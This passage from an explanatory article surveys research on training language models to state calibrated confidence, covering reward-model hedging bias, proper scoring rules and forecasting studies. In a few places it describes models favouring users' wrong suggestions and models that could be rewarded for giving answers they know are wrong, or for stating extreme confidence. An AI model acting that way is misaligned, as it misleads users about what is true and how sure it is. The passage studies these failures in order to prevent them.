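Too strong a correction can do harm. The test that labelled answers with low, medium or high confidence measured the correlation between the label a model favoured and its ability to judge the answer. A full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. A half-strength correction left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged. A developer therefore needs some questions with known answers to choose the strength.

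The method failed on sycophancy, because Fein and colleagues could not stop reward models from favouring a user's wrong suggestions without side effects, such as making them favour right suggestions less. They think agreement with the user overlaps with signals needed for judging answers inside the reward model. A hedge is a simpler feature, because adding "I'm not entirely sure" changes an answer in much the same way whatever the question.

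### How a correction can create another bias

Fein and colleagues tested the hedging correction on reward models' scores, but did not train a language model on the corrected scores. Three of the same researchers later showed why the difference matters. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model and a penalty for length:

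reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The researchers ran the training four times at each of three values of λ. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the largest penalty.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
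| Chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, however, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have judged the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalising length discourages hedging, because hedges add words.

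The reward model Skywork-Llama-8B lost 27 points of accuracy when the correct answer was hedged. Still, in the runs without a penalty, training on its scores left the small model's stated confidence where it had started. So a reward model with a strong bias against hedges does not necessarily make the model trained on it state more confidence. However, the runs lasted only 600 steps, and the researchers measured confidence as a number, not as tone.

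Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can establish that a correction worked. Training moves a language model towards new answers, which depend on the starting model. In the proof, the reward model, the correction and the test data stay the same, and only the starting model varies. One starting model improves without picking up a new bias, another improves but picks one up, a third trades one bias for another without improving, and a fourth gets worse because the correction removed something useful.

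The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out the bad outcomes. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different starting models, or to pick the best of many answers from each, then reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. If the correction targets hedging, the developer would also want to know whether the model had begun to hedge everything.

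### Rewards that depend on how good the answer is

A developer can make the reward for confidence depend on the quality of the answer, instead of removing the effect of confidence on the reward. Leng and colleagues did this in two ways that don't need an answer key.

One method starts with pairs of answers that raters have already compared and attaches a high and a low confidence score to each answer. It then retrains the reward model to prefer the high score on the answer raters chose and the low score on the one they rejected.

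The other method leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. The system removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what remains, and compares that score, r, with a running average of recent scores:

reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the running average is 1.0, the formula gives these rewards:

| Score of the answer alone | States 20% | States 50% | States 90% |
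|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (better than average) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 (worse than average) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Both methods calibrated models better than ordinary RLHF did. With the retrained reward model, Llama3-8B's calibration error on school mathematics was 6.4 points lower and its accuracy 2.7 points higher. Asking the model to state its confidence during training was not enough by itself. When the researchers did this but kept the original reward model, calibration was worse than with either method.

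However, the formula favors extreme confidence because the reward is linear in s. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of scoring 0.5 above average and a 30% chance of scoring 0.5 below. Its expected score is 0.2 above average, so the confidence term is worth 0.4 × (s − 0.5) on average, which is 0.08 if the model states 70% and 0.20 if it states 100%. The model always does best by stating 0% or 100%, as it does when raters choose between advisors. The retrained reward model has the same tendency because it also learned from choices between a high and a low score. Both methods can teach a model to be less sure of its worse answers, which is better than being sure of everything, but they can't teach it to state 70% when it is right 70% of the time.

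"Good" here also means that raters liked the answer. If raters tend to like a certain fluent falsehood, both methods reward the model for assigning it high confidence.

### Scoring the stated probability

A proper scoring rule fixes the problem of extremes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence, q, and rewarded it with the formula that would favour Advisor A:

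reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − Brier score

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is p minus the average Brier score, p(1 − p) + (q − p)². This simplifies to

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right, and the second is zero only if the model states the true probability that its answer is right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model scores 0.36 on average by stating 60% and 0.20 by stating 100%. If the answer has a 30% chance, the model can score at most 0.09 on average.

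Without the point for being right, a model could learn to give answers it knows are wrong. If the reward were only the negative Brier score, the honest 60% answer would average −0.24, while answering "Paris" with 0% confidence when asked for the capital of Mauritania would score a perfect zero. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration carried this risk. Some other proper scoring rules have the same problem even with the extra point. The logarithmic score, for example, has no limit on its penalty for confident errors, and under it the honest 60% answer averages −0.07, still less than the zero for the deliberate error.

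The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. A model rewarded only for correct answers reached 63.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.37. The combined reward reduced the error to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1%. On mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy.

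The combined reward improved calibration more than having the model reason about its doubts. When the model trained only for correctness analysed its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

Before the main training, the researchers had one version of the model warm up by imitating 500 written analyses of uncertainty from a larger model. The warm-up helped on mathematics, and this version ended up with the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up. They suspect that the imitation stage caused the model to lose some of its existing knowledge.

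Later methods extend the idea to longer answers. LoVeC, a 2025 method, uses reinforcement learning to make a model attach a confidence score to every statement it writes, according to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026). ORCE, from 2026, trains the answer and the confidence separately.

### Scoring what the listener believes

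Most everyday advice contains no percentage for a scoring rule to score, but a developer can score the listener's belief instead. According to Damani and colleagues, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) did this by training a speaker whose reward depended on how confident a listener judged it to be. Meyer and colleagues report that Band and colleagues (2024) trained models to express uncertainty in long answers in a way that supports people's later decisions.

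A simple version shows why this could work. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question. A listener reads its reply and estimates the chance that it is correct, and the developer penalises the model by the Brier score of that estimate.

| Reply | Listener's estimate | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "It's Nouakchott." | 95% | 0.36 |
| "I'm fairly sure it's Nouakchott." | 65% | 0.24 |
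| "I'm really not sure. Nouakchott, perhaps?" | 20% | 0.40 |

The middle reply does best because it leaves the listener with roughly the right belief. The plain statement does badly even though it doesn't state a confidence level, which matches how users treated plain answers in Zhou and colleagues' game. The method also penalizes needless hesitation, so it doesn't simply teach the model to hedge.

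This training depends on the listener interpreting hedges as people do. If a developer uses a second model as the listener, and that model treats "fairly sure" as 65% while people take it to mean 85%, the trained advisor will mislead people. People's interpretations can also change. In Zhou and colleagues' game, users who had encountered false certainty began to read the advisor's hedges differently. The developer also still has to know whether the advisor's answer was correct.

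### Human forecasters whose forecasts count

Human forecasters have also worked under a proper scoring rule, on questions much closer to strategic advice than trivia is. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses three years of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In the data, 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Forecasters gave a probability for every possible outcome, could revise their forecasts until the question closed, and saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard.

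On average they were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were overconfident by about two points, compared with an average of nine in a review of earlier studies and 12 among the political experts in Philip Tetlock's long-running survey. Tetlock's experts were more than 20 points overconfident about long-term outcomes in their own fields.

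The researchers randomly assigned some people to an hour of online training, and some to teams of about 15 who discussed their forecasts online. The training covered how to find comparable past events and average several opinions, warned against both overconfidence and excess caution, and included a quiz with feedback on people's confidence. The table shows each group's average overconfidence in percentage points.

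| | No training | One hour of training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Working in a team | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The benefit of training lasted all year. This is encouraging for rater training, but only indirectly, because the forecasters learned to judge their own claims, while raters have to judge someone else's.

Even these forecasters were certain too often. They made 7.8% of their forecasts with 100% confidence, and 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of the forecasts they made with 95% confidence.

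The tournament can't prove that scoring produced the good calibration, because there was no unscored group for comparison. Forecasters were also well calibrated from the start, and people with three years' experience did no better than newcomers, so they don't seem to have learned it gradually from feedback. Moore and colleagues admit that their data reveal little about the cause. The participants were also unusual, in that about a quarter had doctorates and most spent several hours a week on the task for little money.

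The forecasters' incentives may explain part of the result. The researchers note that, unlike experts who appear in the media or sell books, these forecasters had little to gain from bold claims. They also weren't competing for buyers who judged them by how sure they sounded, as the advisors in Radzevick and Moore's experiments were.

### When there are too few outcomes

Every method that taught a model to state accurate probabilities required known outcomes, which are scarce for the kinds of advice where mistakes are hardest to notice. IARPA's tournament produced 344 resolved questions in three years, while Damani and colleagues trained one small model on 20,000. IARPA had also selected questions with clear answers that would usually arrive within a year. A company's choice of strategy has no such clear or prompt answer. If a developer falls back on human preference to train a model on such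 advice, the training signal again includes the raters' biases.

Developers can get more questions with checkable outcomes by breaking a slow question into faster ones, as the official did when she used next year's inspections to check a three-year forecast. They can also use past events that happened after a model's training text ends, because the developer has the result but the training text doesn't include it. Neither method helps with a negotiation, because nobody learns what a different offer would have achieved.

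Answer keys contain mistakes as well. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions. Automatic marking put their accuracy at 86% and 88%, but it rose to 91% and 92% after the researchers checked every apparent error by hand and dropped one disputed question. The marking program had rejected "James Hazell" or "Hazell" because it didn't match the listed form of the name. If a key wrongly rejects 5% of the answers from a model that is always right, a proper scoring rule trains that model to state 95% confidence.

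### Whether calibration carries over

A developer with little outcome data in one field could hope that calibration learned in another will carry over. Damani and colleagues tested their models on subjects outside the training data. The table shows the average results, including those for a separate model they trained only to predict whether the answers were right.

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy on new subjects | Calibration error on new subjects |
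|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-paragraph questions | No training | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Multi-paragraph questions | Reward for correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Multi-paragraph questions | Reward for correctness, separate confidence model | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Multi-paragraph questions | Correctness and Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | No training | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Reward for correctness | 52.5% | 0.49 |
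| Mathematics | Reward for correctness, separate confidence model | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier score | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The combined reward roughly halved the calibration error on subjects the model had not trained on, while the reward for correctness alone slightly increased it. But the remaining error of 0.21 was seven times the 0.03 that the same model achieved on familiar questions, and the researchers call such errors high. On new subjects, the model's confidence in contradictory answers to one question often added up to more than 100%.

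The model trained on multi-paragraph questions gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time on familiar questions and 68% of the time on new ones. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well on new questions, but its overall level of confidence was no longer accurate. If this pattern is general, a developer could correct the overall level in a new field with a fairly small sample of outcomes. The pattern was weaker for the model trained on mathematics, whose figure fell from 67% on familiar questions to 60% on new ones.

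The new subjects ranged from trivia to graduate-level science, but they all had answer keys, so none involved advice on strategy, policy or negotiation. The model also had to give its confidence as a number in a fixed format, so the tests don't show whether it would express the right amount of doubt when a user simply asks it a question.

### Percentages and ranges in place of self-doubt

A developer can also train a model to state its doubt as a probability or a range, which listeners accept more readily than "I'm not sure". This takes little effort, needs no answer key, and gives the user more information.

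Stated confidence may be falsely precise. Meyer and colleagues kept each model's answers fixed and asked for its confidence again in two ways, by paraphrasing the request and by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold only because the question had changed. The study was small, with fewer than ten wrong answers per model, but it suggests that the last digit of a figure like "73%" may be meaningless.

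An eight-point shift adds only 0.08², or less than 0.01, to the Brier score, but it can change a decision. In the treaty example, the official should buy the contingency plan if the chance of compliance is below 75%. If her advisor's honest estimate is 70% but the way she phrases the question raises it to 78%, she won't buy the plan, and her expected cost rises from 25 to 30. Rounding to "about 70%" would be more honest, and she could ask the same question several ways to see how much the answer changes.

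Asking a model the same question again is a less useful check, because it can repeat its mistake. Meyer and colleagues had each model answer every question three more times. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers every time, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight.

Listener approval also wouldn't teach a model how wide to make its forecast ranges, because Gaertig and Simmons found that listeners were equally persuaded by narrower and wider ones. A developer can score ranges against outcomes, but the score has to penalize width as well as misses. Otherwise a model could score well with ranges too wide to be useful, such as a forecast that a basketball game will finish with between 0 and 1,000 points.
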